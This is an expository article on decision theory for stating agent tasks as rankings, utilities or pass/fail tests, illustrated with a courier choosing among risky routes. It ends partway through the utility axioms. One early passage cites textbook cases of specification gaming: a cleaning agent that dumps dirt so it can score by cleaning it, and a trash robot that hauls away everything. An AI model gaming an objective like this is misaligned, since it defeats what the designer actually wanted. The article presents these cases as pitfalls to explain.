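# Ordinal, cardinal and success-or-failure preferences as task specifications for agents

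## Agents, outcomes and three ways to state a task

A task specification is a statement of what an agent should bring about. It can take several forms. An ordinal specification only ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. A cardinal specification gives each outcome a number, and the differences between the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another. A binary specification is a test that each outcome passes or fails. Two designers who agree on which outcome is best can still get different behaviour from their agents if one writes a ranking and the other a pass-or-fail test. Decision theory, the study of how an agent with given preferences should choose, supplies most of these concepts, which AI researchers use to describe the tasks they give to programs and robots.

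### Agents, environments and runs

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from the first edition of their AI textbook, define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. They mean the definition as a tool for analysing systems, and it covers a person, a robot and the square-root key on a calculator. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in course slides also titled *Intelligent Agents*, narrow it to a computer system that acts autonomously to meet objectives that someone has delegated to it. Such an agent needs a task specification because its objectives come from someone else.

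In the slides' model, the environment is always in one of a finite number of states. The agent performs an action, the environment moves to a new state, and this repeats. The resulting sequence of states and actions, e₀, α₀, e₁, α₁, e₂, …, is a run, which many authors call a trajectory. Each run that ends in an action has a set of possible next states. This set can depend on everything that has happened so far, and it can have several members because the same action can have different results. If the set is empty, the run is over.

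A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. Wooldridge and colleagues identify the agent with such a rule, a function from the history so far to the next action. Because the action can depend on history, a courier that returns to the front door after knocking there can go round to the back instead of knocking again. A thermostat has a simpler policy, which depends only on the current temperature.

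The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In one of the slides' exercises, the environment moves from e₀ to e₂ with probability 0.9 and from e₂ to e₄ with probability 0.4, so the run that ends in e₄ has probability 0.36. The probabilities of all the runs that a policy can produce add up to one. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a probability distribution over runs, and a task specification has to give the agent some basis for preferring one distribution to another.

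### Stating what to achieve instead of how

A designer could instead write the policy by hand. For chess, Russell and Norvig estimate that a complete table, with an action for every sequence of observations, would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, which is too many for anyone to build. Rules such as "if the car in front is braking, brake" make the table much smaller, but they have the purpose of the journey built into them. A taxi that follows rules for when to turn left and when to go straight on can reach only one destination, and the designer has to replace the rules for a new one. If the designer supplies the destination and a model of how the world responds to the taxi's actions, the taxi can work out the turns itself. If it starts to rain, this taxi only has to update its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour changes accordingly, whereas the rule-following taxi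 needs many new rules.

In the "Designing Agents" section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (third edition, 2023; online at artint.info), David Poole and Alan Mackworth explain that AI generally differs from ordinary programming because an AI representation typically specifies what the computer should compute but not how. For example, a person can ask a robot to get coffee without giving it detailed instructions, and much of the robot's reasoning is then a search for a way to do it.

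The drawback is that the wording of the task matters more. Poole and Mackworth imagine a delivery robot ordered to take all of the trash to the garbage can. The only way to guarantee that no trash remains may be to take everything in the building there, which no one wants. Russell and Norvig describe a cleaning agent scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. The robot's order is a pass/fail test and the cleaner's score is a quantity, so this kind of mistake can occur with either form. Ranking shifts by the weight of dirt collected would fail in the same way. Designers decide what to ask for separately from the form in which they ask for it, and the rest of this section concerns the form.

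A specification also doesn't have to be part of the agent. Russell and Norvig treat the performance measure as a standard that outside observers impose, and they point out that a program can do well by that standard without stating it explicitly, as a calculator's square-root function does. So a designer can have the agent consult the specification when it decides, or use the specification to judge and improve an agent that never consults it.

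### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is whatever the preferences are about, and the designer chooses what counts as one. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, allow an outcome to be the state in which a plan ends or the entire history of states over the agent's lifetime. They require only that the set of outcomes distinguish all the consequences that the agent cares about and that its actions may affect. In their example, a hungry monkey wants bananas. If "has bananas" and "has no bananas" are the only two outcomes, no form of preference over them can depend on how long the monkey took, how many bananas it got or whether it slipped on a peel along the way.

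A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. In this sense, any action with an uncertain result is a lottery. The usual notation is [p₁: o₁, p₂: o₂, …], so a coin toss for a cup of tea is [0.5: tea, 0.5: nothing]. A certain outcome is the special case in which one probability equals 1.

A preference relation compares outcomes two at a time. An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ⪰ B, when A is at least as desirable as B. If it also weakly prefers B to A, it is indifferent between them (A ∼ B); otherwise, it strictly prefers A (A ≻ B). Decision theorists usually impose two conditions on the relation. Poole and Mackworth give a reason for each in *Preferences and Utility*, from the second edition of their textbook on artint.info.

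Completeness requires that for any two outcomes A and B, the agent weakly prefers A to B, B to A, or both. One argument for it is that an agent must act, and if its available actions lead to A and to B, then by acting it explicitly or implicitly prefers one to the other. This argument is not decisive, because an agent with no view about A and B would also have to do something, and its choice would then be arbitrary. The University of Toronto's lecture slides *Utility Theory* leave open whether two outcomes that the agent does not rank are equally good or incomparable. For a designer, completeness mostly means specifying how the agent should compare every pair of outcomes.

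Transitivity requires that if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C. The argument for it is that an agent that violates it can be led to pay repeatedly for nothing. For example, an agent might find cappuccino at least as good as black coffee and black coffee at least as good as tea, yet strictly prefer tea to cappuccino. If it holds a cappuccino, it will pay a small sum to swap it for tea. It will then exchange the tea for black coffee, and the black coffee for cappuccino, because it finds each new drink at least as good as the one it gives up. It now has its original drink and less money, and it will pay again. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The argument assumes that the agent judges each swap separately, without looking ahead to later ones, but it does show the risk a designer takes by specifying cyclic preferences.

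When both conditions hold, the outcomes fall into a single order from best to worst, with ties allowed. But an agent that acts under uncertainty has to choose between lotteries, and according to the University of Toronto slides, the ordering of outcomes is not enough for that. Much of the difference between ordinal and cardinal specifications comes from this limitation.

### Three kinds of specification

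An ordinal specification ranks the outcomes. A designer can write the ranking with numbers, called ordinal utilities, by giving better outcomes higher numbers and equally good outcomes the same number. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

A cardinal specification assigns outcomes numbers whose differences can be compared, so the step from C to B can be twice as large as the step from B to A. An agent can average these numbers over a lottery, weighting each by its probability, to get the lottery's expected utility.

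A binary specification uses a function called a success predicate to assign each outcome or run a 1 for success or a 0 for failure.

The precise way to tell the kinds apart is to ask how far one can change the numbers without changing the task.

| Specification | What it distinguishes | What it leaves out | Rescalings that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which of two outcomes is better, or that they are equally good | How much better | Any strictly increasing one |
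| Cardinal | The order, and how large one difference is compared with another | A natural zero and a natural unit | Only positive affine ones: multiply by a positive number and add a constant |
| Binary | Success from failure | Every difference among successes and every difference among failures | Any that keeps the same two classes in the same order |

Utilities of 3 for cappuccino, 2 for black coffee and 1 for tea give the same ordinal ranking as utilities of 100, 2 and 1. As cardinal utilities, the two sets differ, because black coffee is halfway between the other two drinks on the first scale but barely better than tea on the second. Multiplying the first set by 10 and adding 5 gives 35, 25 and 15, which keeps black coffee at the halfway point and so leaves the cardinal specification unchanged. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same type of change. The University of Toronto slides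 state that any positive affine transformation of a utility function induces the same ordering over lotteries.

For a binary specification, Wellman and Doyle observe that any two-valued utility function represents a single goal, provided that achieving the goal gets the higher value. Success and failure could be 1 and 0, or 12 and −5, because two values have only one difference between them and no other difference to compare it with. A binary specification is therefore both a ranking with two levels and a cardinal scale with two points, which is why it can seem to belong with either. It differs from other rankings and scales in treating all successes as equally good and all failures as equally bad.

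A binary specification gives every run a utility of either 0 or 1, with nothing in between. In Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent pushes tiles into holes that appear and vanish, Wooldridge and colleagues define the utility of a run as the number of holes filled divided by the number that appeared. This specification is not binary, since an agent that fills three of four holes scores 0.75. Under the binary test "fill every hole", the same run scores 0, the same as a run in which the agent never moves.

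### The distinction in AI textbooks

Poole and Mackworth's *Agent Design Space* (artint.info, third edition) treats preference as one of ten dimensions along which agent designs vary. It first divides preferences into goals and complex preferences. Goals are then either achievement goals or maintenance goals. An achievement goal is a proposition that must be true in some final state, for example that Sam has coffee. A maintenance goal is a proposition that must be true in every state the agent visits, for example that the robot has made no mess and hurt no one. Both are binary, but checking a maintenance goal requires looking at the whole run rather than just the final state.

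Complex preferences involve trade-offs, and Poole and Mackworth divide them into ordinal preferences, where only the ordering matters, and cardinal preferences, where magnitudes matter too. Their ordinal example is Sam, who prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea. Sam's preference becomes cardinal if he will tolerate more mess in the preparation when the coffee is exceptionally good, because the robot's choice then depends on how much mess a given improvement in taste is worth. The second edition's version of *Agent Design Space* on artint.info defines both terms in the same words as the 2023 edition.

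The textbook's summary table, however, lists only "goals" and "complex preferences", and other textbooks make the same main distinction. Russell and Norvig contrast goals, which they say distinguish only crudely between "happy" and "unhappy" states, with utility, which assigns a real number to each state or sequence of states. Many series of actions will get a taxi to its destination, but the goal alone does not distinguish the quick, safe or cheap ones from the rest. They do not treat rankings as a separate category. Each of the three ways to state a task is thus standard, but authors who can use numbers often don't discuss rankings separately.

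Poole and Mackworth, on artint.info, draw similar distinctions between kinds of solution to a task. An optimal solution is the best by some measure, which they say is typically ordinal. A robot that should take out as much trash as possible needs only to know that more is better. If it must also keep its journey short, someone has to state how much extra distance a further item of trash is worth, and that requires a cardinal measure. A satisficing solution is one that is good enough, such as taking out three items, and this is a binary test. Poole and Mackworth add that cardinal measures allow approximation, so the robot may accept a route within 10 per cent of the shortest distance. That example needs slightly more than a cardinal scale. It relies on distance having a true zero, because adding a constant to every distance would change which routes fall within 10 per cent. If the tolerance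 were instead a share of the gap between the best and worst routes, the same routes would qualify after any positive affine change.

### A courier with three routes

A courier agent with one parcel to deliver will serve as the example for comparing the three kinds throughout. There are four possible outcomes, from best to worst: the parcel arrives on time, arrives late, goes back to the sender, or is lost. Only these final states matter, not the length of the journey or the battery charge it uses. The courier must choose one of three routes before it sets off, and it knows the probability of each outcome on each route.

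| Route | On time | Late | Returned to sender | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Steady | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each row is a lottery. The fast route, for example, is [0.7: on time, 0.3: lost]. The designer can give the courier just the ranking of the four outcomes. Alternatively, the designer can assign each outcome a utility, which requires deciding how bad a lost parcel is compared with a late one. A success predicate requires deciding which outcomes count as successes. A late parcel might count as a success because it arrived, or as a failure because the customer paid for punctuality. All of these specifications can be consistent with on time being best and lost being worst, yet still lead the courier to take different routes.

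## Ordinal preferences, which only rank outcomes

The courier's whole ordinal specification is this ranking: on time ≻ late ≻ returned ≻ lost. Programs and proofs usually work with numbers, so it helps to know when a ranking has an ordinal utility function. A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes always has one. Numbering the outcomes from worst to best, with tied outcomes sharing a number, produces it. Here lost gets 1, returned 2, late 3 and on time 4.

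### Rankings of a continuum

The same idea works for an infinite list of outcomes. We go through the list in order and assign each new outcome a fraction between those of its neighbours in the ranking so far. Such a fraction always exists, because there is another fraction between any two different fractions. The difficulty starts when outcomes vary continuously, because they can't be listed.

Suppose a designer scores every journey from 0 to 1 on both safety and speed, and wants safety to come first. A journey with safety x and speed y is better than one with safety x′ and speed y′ if x > x′, or if x = x′ and y > y′. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then by the second if the first letters match. The ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it.

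To see why, suppose there were such a function u. For every safety level a, the journey (a, 1) is better than (a, 0), so there is a gap between u(a, 0) and the larger number u(a, 1). If b is a higher safety level than a, then (b, 0) is better than (a, 1), so the gap for b lies entirely above the gap for a. Every gap contains a rational number, and the gaps never overlap, so we can assign each safety level a different rational number. Since the rational numbers can be arranged in a list, the safety levels could be too. But the safety levels are all the real numbers between 0 and 1, which cannot be arranged in a list, so u cannot exist.

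*On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) traces this example to a 1954 article by the economist Gérard Debreu and extends it to rankings that use one formula first and another to break ties. For example, no utility function represents a ranking of pairs (x, y) by x + y, with ties broken by xy/(x + y). If the tie-breaking formula were also x + y, it would break no ties, and the sum itself would be a utility function. *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (Varma, 1989) explains that a utility function exists exactly when the outcomes have a countable order-dense subset. The members of such a subset can be listed, and for any two outcomes of different rank, at least one member ranks between them or level with one of them. In the safety example, the subset would need a separate member for every safety level.

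Debreu's article gives conditions that are often easier to check. Suppes (1955), in a review of *Decision Processes*, the volume containing the article, describes them as sufficient topological conditions for representing a preference ordering by a numerical function. In the most familiar version, the outcomes form a region of ordinary n-dimensional space with no holes or dents, such as a square, and the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that if A ≻ B, then everything sufficiently close to A is still better than everything sufficiently close to B. Under these conditions, a continuous utility function represents the ranking. The lexicographic ranking is not continuous, since (0.5, 1) is better than (0.5, 0), but (0.499, 1) is worse than (0.5, 0), as is every other journey with top speed and safety just below 0.5. A ranking can have a utility function without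 being continuous. For example, a ranking based only on whole hours of delay jumps at each hour, but the number of whole hours, with a minus sign, represents it.

For a programmed agent, the problem mostly disappears because a computer stores each quantity with finite precision. If safety and speed are whole-number scores from 0 to 99, then 100 × safety + speed gives exactly the lexicographic order. Any weight on safety works if it is large enough that no gain in speed can outweigh one point of safety.

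The economist Michael Mandler shows that any preference is a lexicographic ordering of some sequence of binary criteria (an infinite sequence, if necessary), in which the first criterion that separates two outcomes decides their order. Two criteria are enough for the courier's ranking. The first is whether the parcel arrived. The second is whether the result is "on time" or "returned", which puts on time ahead of late among parcels that arrived and returned ahead of lost among the rest. A designer who has only pass/fail tests can therefore still express a full ranking by putting them in order of priority.

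### The ordinal view in economics

Many nineteenth-century economists treated utility as a quantity of satisfaction. Vilfredo Pareto, in his *Manuale di economia politica* (1906), based the theory of consumer choice on rankings instead. John Hicks and Roy Allen developed this approach in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934), where they replaced marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of a good, with the marginal rate of substitution. This is the amount of one good that a consumer would give up for a little more of another.

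A ranking is enough to determine a consumer's marginal rate of substitution. If the consumer has x apples and y oranges and a utility function u, this rate is the ratio of the partial derivatives, uₓ/u_y. For u = xy, it is y/x. Replacing u with f(u), where f is strictly increasing and differentiable, preserves the ranking and, by the chain rule, multiplies both derivatives by f′(u). This factor cancels as long as it isn't zero, so ln(xy) also gives y/x. Marginal utility, however, can change. Under xy, each extra apple adds the same amount, y, while under ln(xy) each one adds less than the last. Whether extra apples bring less and less utility therefore depends on the numbers chosen to represent the ranking.

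A consumer who buys two goods generally adjusts the amounts until the marginal rate of substitution between them equals the ratio of their prices. Economists could therefore explain purchases without measuring satisfaction, provided the consumer knew the outcome of each purchase.

### Choosing among known results

The courier would be in the same position if each route led to one known outcome. It would take the route with the best outcome, or any of those tied for best. An example in the University of Toronto slides shows the advantage over a single goal. A robot fetches drinks for someone who likes coffee best, then orange juice, then tea. If its only goal is "coffee", it has no guidance when the coffee runs out, whereas with the ranking it brings orange juice. Ordinal preferences are also easy to elicit when there are few outcomes, according to the slides. For four outcomes, five well-chosen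 pairwise questions are always enough.

An agent that chooses in this way is consistent across menus. If it picks orange juice from a menu of orange juice, tea and water, it also picks orange juice from a menu of just orange juice and tea, because removing water doesn't change how it ranks the other two. Conversely, if an agent picks one option from every possible menu and is always consistent in this way, an observer can look at what it picks from each pair and work out a ranking that explains all its choices.

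Apparent violations sometimes come from describing the outcomes too coarsely. In a 1957 example, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagine a diner who orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak tartare, but steak tartare when it also has frog legs. No ranking of the three dishes fits both choices. But the diner may take frog legs as a sign that the chef is skilled enough to make good steak tartare. If "steak tartare from a skilled chef" and "steak tartare from an unknown chef" are separate outcomes, a ranking fits both choices. Similarly, if a designer describes the courier's outcomes too coarsely, no ranking will fit what the customer wants.

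### Incomplete rankings and CP-nets

Completeness is often the harder condition for a designer to meet. Suppose that customers also care whether the parcel arrives dry. The designer may be sure that on time is better than late, and dry better than wet, but have no view on whether a wet parcel on time is better than a dry one that is late, so the ranking is incomplete. An agent can still use it by choosing an option that no available alternative beats, but there may be several such options, and the ranking doesn't determine which to choose.

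An incomplete ranking is equivalent to a set of complete rankings in which A counts as better than B only when it ranks higher in all of them. In the parcel example, one complete ranking gives priority to punctuality and another to dryness. Both place an on-time, dry delivery at the top and a late, wet delivery at the bottom, but they order the two outcomes in between differently.

Writing out a full ranking also becomes impractical when outcomes have many features. With 20 yes/no features, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, outcomes to put in order. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) proposes a compact notation built from statements of what is preferred when other things are equal. The paper quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height,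 wood and price, not that every round table is better than every square one.

A CP-net, or conditional preference network, has one node for each feature. For each feature, the designer names its parents, the other features that affect which value is better, and then ranks the feature's values for each combination of values of its parents. In one of the paper's examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. Soup is the parent of wine. These three statements determine the whole order:

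fish soup with white wine ≻ fish soup with red wine ≻ vegetable soup with red wine ≻ vegetable soup with white wine.

Both dinners in the middle comparison have red wine, so the diner's preference between soups determines the ranking. This makes getting the soup wrong worse than getting the wine wrong, although the diner never compared the two. Boutilier and colleagues point out that, in general, a parent's preferences have priority over its children's. A designer who draws an arrow from one feature to another therefore also makes the first one more important, perhaps without intending to.

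A larger net can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In a second version of the dinner, the diner also prefers meat to fish as the main course, and wants fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish. Two complete rankings of the eight dinners fit these preferences, and they differ only on whether meat with vegetable soup and white wine is better than fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first dinner has the preferred main course but the wrong soup and wine, while the second has only the main course wrong.

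Finding the best outcome is easy as long as the arrows contain no cycle. The agent starts with the features that have no parents and sets each feature in turn to its best value given the values already chosen. The time needed grows linearly with the number of features, and the method also works if some values are already fixed. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to display medical records. A physician's CP-net specifies how to present each image and note, and whenever a viewer opens or hides an item, the system works out the best arrangement of the others.

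Comparing two arbitrary outcomes is much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that this is NP-hard even without cycles, which means that no one knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that for CP-nets that may contain cycles, comparing outcomes and checking whether the statements are consistent are both PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. An agent needs such comparisons to choose between two given plans, but may never need them if it only has to find the best feasible outcome.

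Statements of indifference can also make preferences inconsistent. Suppose someone doesn't mind whether her shoes are red or black but wants her bag to match them. If she states the indifference as "other things equal", red shoes with a red bag are exactly as good as black shoes with a red bag, which are worse than black shoes with a black bag. Black shoes with a black bag are as good as red shoes with a black bag, which are worse than red shoes with a red bag. Red shoes with a red bag are therefore worse than themselves, so no ranking satisfies her statements. Boutilier and colleagues give an abstract version of this case and suggest treating the two features as one.

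### What all increasing utilities agree on

Boutilier and colleagues explicitly set risk aside, but the courier has to choose between lotteries, and the ranking alone does not order all of them. Suppose the designer writes the ranking as 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the courier averages these numbers, weighted by probability. The fast route gets 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and the steady route gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, so the courier takes the fast one. With 10, 9, 8 and 0, which give the same ranking, the fast route gets 7 and the steady route gets 8.9, so it takes the steady one. The choice depends on the spacing of the numbers, which the ranking does not determine.

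Some comparisons between routes do not depend on the spacing between outcomes. We can find them by comparing, for each level of the ranking, how likely each route is to do at least that well.

| Probability of a result at least as good as | Fast | Steady | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Late | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Returned | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Lost | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One lottery stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level, and more likely to reach at least one. The steady route dominates the slow one because it is more likely to give a result at least as good as late, and the other rows are equal. Neither the fast route nor the steady route dominates the other, because fast has a higher probability in the first row (0.7 against 0) and a lower one in the second (0.7 against 0.9). Neither fast nor slow dominates the other either.

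Dominance captures everything that a ranking implies about lotteries for an agent that maximises expected utility. More precisely, one lottery dominates another exactly when it has the higher expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking. To prove this for finitely many outcomes, number the levels from 1 (worst) to n (best). Let dₖ be the step in utility from level k − 1 to level k, which is positive but otherwise arbitrary, and let G_L(k) be the probability that lottery L reaches level k or better. Each outcome's utility is the utility of the worst outcome plus all the steps below it, so the expected utility of L is

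u(worst) + d₂G_L(2) + d₃G_L(3) + … + dₙG_L(n).

The expected utility of L minus that of another lottery M is therefore the sum of dₖ × [G_L(k) − G_M(k)] over the levels from 2 to n. If L dominates M, no bracket is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive whatever the steps are. If L does not dominate M, either all the brackets are zero and the lotteries tie under every utility function, or some bracket is negative. If a bracket is negative and the step at that level is large enough relative to the others, the negative term outweighs the rest and M has the higher expected utility.

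For the courier, let a be the gain in utility from late to on time, b the gain from returned to late, and c the gain from lost to returned. The steady route's expected utility exceeds the slow route's by 0.1b, which is always positive. The fast route's expected utility minus the steady route's is 0.7a − 0.2b − 0.3c, which is positive if punctuality matters enough and negative if losing a parcel is bad enough. To choose between these two routes by expected utility, the designer has to say how large the gains are relative to one another.

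### Rules that need only the ranking

The designer could instead give the courier a rule for choosing between lotteries that doesn't use the size of the steps. Two simple rules, maximin and maximax, also ignore the probabilities. An agent that follows maximin chooses the action whose worst possible result is best, and one that follows maximax chooses the action whose best possible result is best. The worst result is a lost parcel on the fast route and a returned one on the other two, so a maximin courier avoids the fast route. But it has no reason to prefer the steady route to the slow one, even though steady dominates slow. A maximax courier takes the fast route because it is the only one on which the parcel can arrive on time.

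Some rules look equally simple but depend on more than the order of the values. One is minimax regret, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage. The regret of an action in a given state of the world is how far its value falls short of the best action's value in that state, and the rule selects the action with the smallest maximum regret. The Toronto slides illustrate it with four actions whose values in four possible states are (2, 2, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1, 1), (0, 4, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0). The rule selects the fourth action, which has a maximum regret of 1. If the 4 becomes 100, the order of all the values is unchanged, but the fourth action's maximum regret rises to 97 and the agent should switch to the third, whose maximum regret is still 2. Because regret is a difference between values, the rule requires preferences that specify the size of those differences.

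In the same volume as Debreu's article, the mathematician John Milnor examined four rules for choosing without known probabilities, including maximin and minimax regret. As Suppes reports, Milnor showed that none of the four has every property on a list of intuitively desirable ones, and that each corresponds to its own subset of those properties. So a designer who picks one of these rules is also choosing which desirable properties to give up.

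### Maximising a quantile

When the courier knows the probabilities, it can use them without measuring how much better one outcome is than another. To find a lottery's τ-quantile, where τ is a number between 0 and 1, the courier ranks the outcomes from worst to best and adds up their probabilities in that order. The τ-quantile is the first outcome at which the running total reaches τ, so the 0.5-quantile is the median. An agent that maximises a quantile chooses the lottery whose τ-quantile ranks highest. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) defines these preferences by replacing the expectation in the expected utility formula with the quantile.

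On the fast route, the running total is 0.3 at "lost" and 1 at "on time". On the steady route, it is 0.1 at "returned" and 1 at "late", and on the slow route, it is 0.2 at "returned" and 1 at "late". The courier's choice therefore depends on τ as follows.

| τ | Fast | Steady | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Lost | Returned | Returned | Steady or slow |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.2 | Lost | Late | Returned | Steady |
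| Above 0.2, up to 0.3 | Lost | Late | Late | Steady or slow |
| Above 0.3 | On time | Late | Late | Fast |

The median courier takes the fast route. A courier that uses the 0.25-quantile avoids it but, like the maximin courier, cannot distinguish the steady route from the slow one. Setting τ to 0.15 distinguishes them, but only because 0.15 happens to lie between the two routes' probabilities of a returned parcel. It is safer to add a second rule that breaks ties in favour of a dominating lottery. This rule also needs only the ranking of outcomes.

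The econometrician Charles Manski proposed quantile maximisation in 1988, in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty*. It suits an ordinal specification mainly because a strictly increasing rescaling of the utilities cannot change the choice. The fast route's median outcome is "on time" whether arriving on time is worth 3 or 10. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) contrasts an expected-utility maximiser, who expresses an attitude to risk in the shape of the utility function, with a quantile maximiser, who expresses it in the choice of the quantile τ. A higher τ means more willingness to take risks. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) lists the ability to handle categorical outcomes among the advantages of quantiles. The courier's outcomes are categorical, since "returned to sender" has no natural numerical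 value.

*Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) credits Christopher Chambers (2009) with axioms for quantiles as functions of a probability distribution, and Marzena Rostek (2010) with axioms for the preferences of an agent that maximises them. Suppose a rule gives every lottery a value on a continuous scale of outcomes. Two conditions on this rule are enough to show how quantiles arise. The first is that only order matters, so applying an increasing function to the scale changes each lottery's value by the same function. The second is that a lottery never gets a better value than one that dominates it.

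The value of a lottery with only two possible outcomes, one good and one bad, must be one of those outcomes. If it were any other point, stretching the scale could move that point while leaving both outcomes in place, which would change the value of an unchanged lottery. Whether the value is the good outcome or the bad one can depend only on the probability of the good one, because stretching can turn any such pair of outcomes into any other. By the dominance condition, raising that probability can never change the value from good to bad, so there must be a cut-off. For any given level, a lottery with more outcomes dominates one two-outcome lottery and is dominated by another, and all three have the same probability of reaching that level. The same cut-off therefore applies at every level, and a rule with a single cut-off for reaching a level is a quantile rule.

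The rule that these two conditions lead to ignores a lot, though both seem natural for an agent that has only a ranking. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) notes that maximising a quantile respects stochastic dominance only weakly, so a dominated lottery never ranks higher but can tie. A courier that maximises the median is indifferent between the fast route and a route that is certain to be on time, and would still be indifferent if the fast route's probability of losing the parcel rose from 0.3 to 0.49. At 0.5, the median outcome becomes a lost parcel. The designer who sets τ therefore decides how large a chance of disaster the courier should disregard, a decision about risk that the ranking of the four outcomes does not contain.

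Quantiles are also awkward to use when uncertainty resolves in stages. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* points out that they don't satisfy the law of iterated expectations, which lets one compute an overall average by averaging the averages of the stages. Suppose the courier finds a depot open with probability 0.6. If it is open, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.6 and is otherwise lost. If it is closed, the parcel is lost. The median result is on time at an open depot, and the depot is more likely to be open than closed, so the median of the medians is also on time. But the overall probability of arriving on time is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the median over the whole journey is a lost parcel. A designer who uses quantiles for a task with several steps has to say whether the quantile applies to the whole run or to each step.

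### Comparing lotteries in pairs

Another rule that uses probabilities but not the size of the steps is to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better result. If the courier sent one parcel by each route, the fast parcel would do better than either of the others whenever it arrived on time, which has probability 0.7. If the results on different routes are independent, the steady route does better than the slow one with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, does worse with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and otherwise ties. A courier following this rule would take the fast route and rank steady above slow, as dominance requires.

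With other lotteries, the rule can fail to produce a ranking. The statistician Bradley Efron designed four dice that show this when a higher face counts as a better outcome.

| Die | Faces | Beats, with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | B |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | C |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | D |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | A |

Die A beats B whenever it shows a 4, and B beats C whenever C shows a 2. Die C beats D if it shows a 6 (probability 1/3), or if it shows a 2 while D shows a 1 (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3). Die D beats A if it shows a 5 (1/2), or if it shows a 1 while A shows a 0 (1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6). Whichever die the agent picks, another one beats it two times out of three. The agent therefore has cyclic preferences among the dice, which a money pump can exploit, even though its ranking of the faces is transitive. Majority voting can produce cycles for a similar reason, and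 these cycles are part of the background to Arrow's theorem on combining people's rankings.

A quantile rule cannot produce a cycle, because it assigns each die one of its faces and ranks the dice by those faces. But different quantile rules choose different dice, even though they all use only the order of the faces. Die A has the highest median, B the highest worst case, C the highest best case and D the highest 0.6-quantile.

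Pairwise comparison can also favour a dominated option if the options' results are not independent. Suppose that traffic is equally likely to be light, normal or heavy, and that the possible results are ranked from 0 (worst) to 5 (best). One route gives results 1, 3 and 5 respectively, and another gives 2, 4 and 0. The first route dominates the second because, for every level, it is at least as likely to give a result at that level or higher. But the second route gives the better result in light and normal traffic, so it wins the comparison with probability 2/3. A designer who adopts this rule is choosing to count how often an option wins and ignore how far apart the results are, so a win by one level counts as much as a loss by five.

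Comparing every option with the same fixed benchmark lottery, drawn independently, removes the cycles. Each outcome's score is its probability of beating the benchmark, with a tie counting as half a win, and an option's score is the average of its outcomes' scores, weighted by probability. If the benchmark is a lottery with the steady route's probabilities, an on-time delivery scores 1, a late one 0.55, a returned parcel 0.05 and a lost one 0, so the fast route scores 0.7 and the steady route 0.5. If the benchmark is a certain return to the sender, the same four outcomes score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the steady route wins by 0.95 to 0.7. In both cases the courier maximises expected utility, with the outcome scores as the utilities. By choosing the benchmark, the designer sets the size of each step between outcomes, which the original ranking left open.

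## Cardinal preferences, which measure degrees

Comparing every option with a benchmark lottery gives the courier's outcomes numerical values, but an arbitrary benchmark may have little to do with what the customer wants. The designer can instead set the values by deciding which risks are worth taking. Suppose the courier could either deliver the parcel late for certain or take a route on which it arrives on time with probability p and is otherwise lost. A designer who would accept the gamble only at a very high p must think a late delivery nearly as good as a punctual one. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built a theory of utility on choices like this in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The first edition discussed the theory mostly in words, and they added the derivation from axioms as an appendix to the second.

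### The axioms and the theorem

The theory requires an agent's preferences to be complete and transitive over lotteries as well as outcomes. It adds two more conditions, in which L, M and N stand for any lotteries, including those with only one possible outcome.

- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there is a probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, for which M ∼ [p: L, 1 − p: N].
- Independence: L ⪰ M exactly when [p: L, 1 − p: N] ⪰ [p: M, 1 − p: N], for every N and every p above 0.

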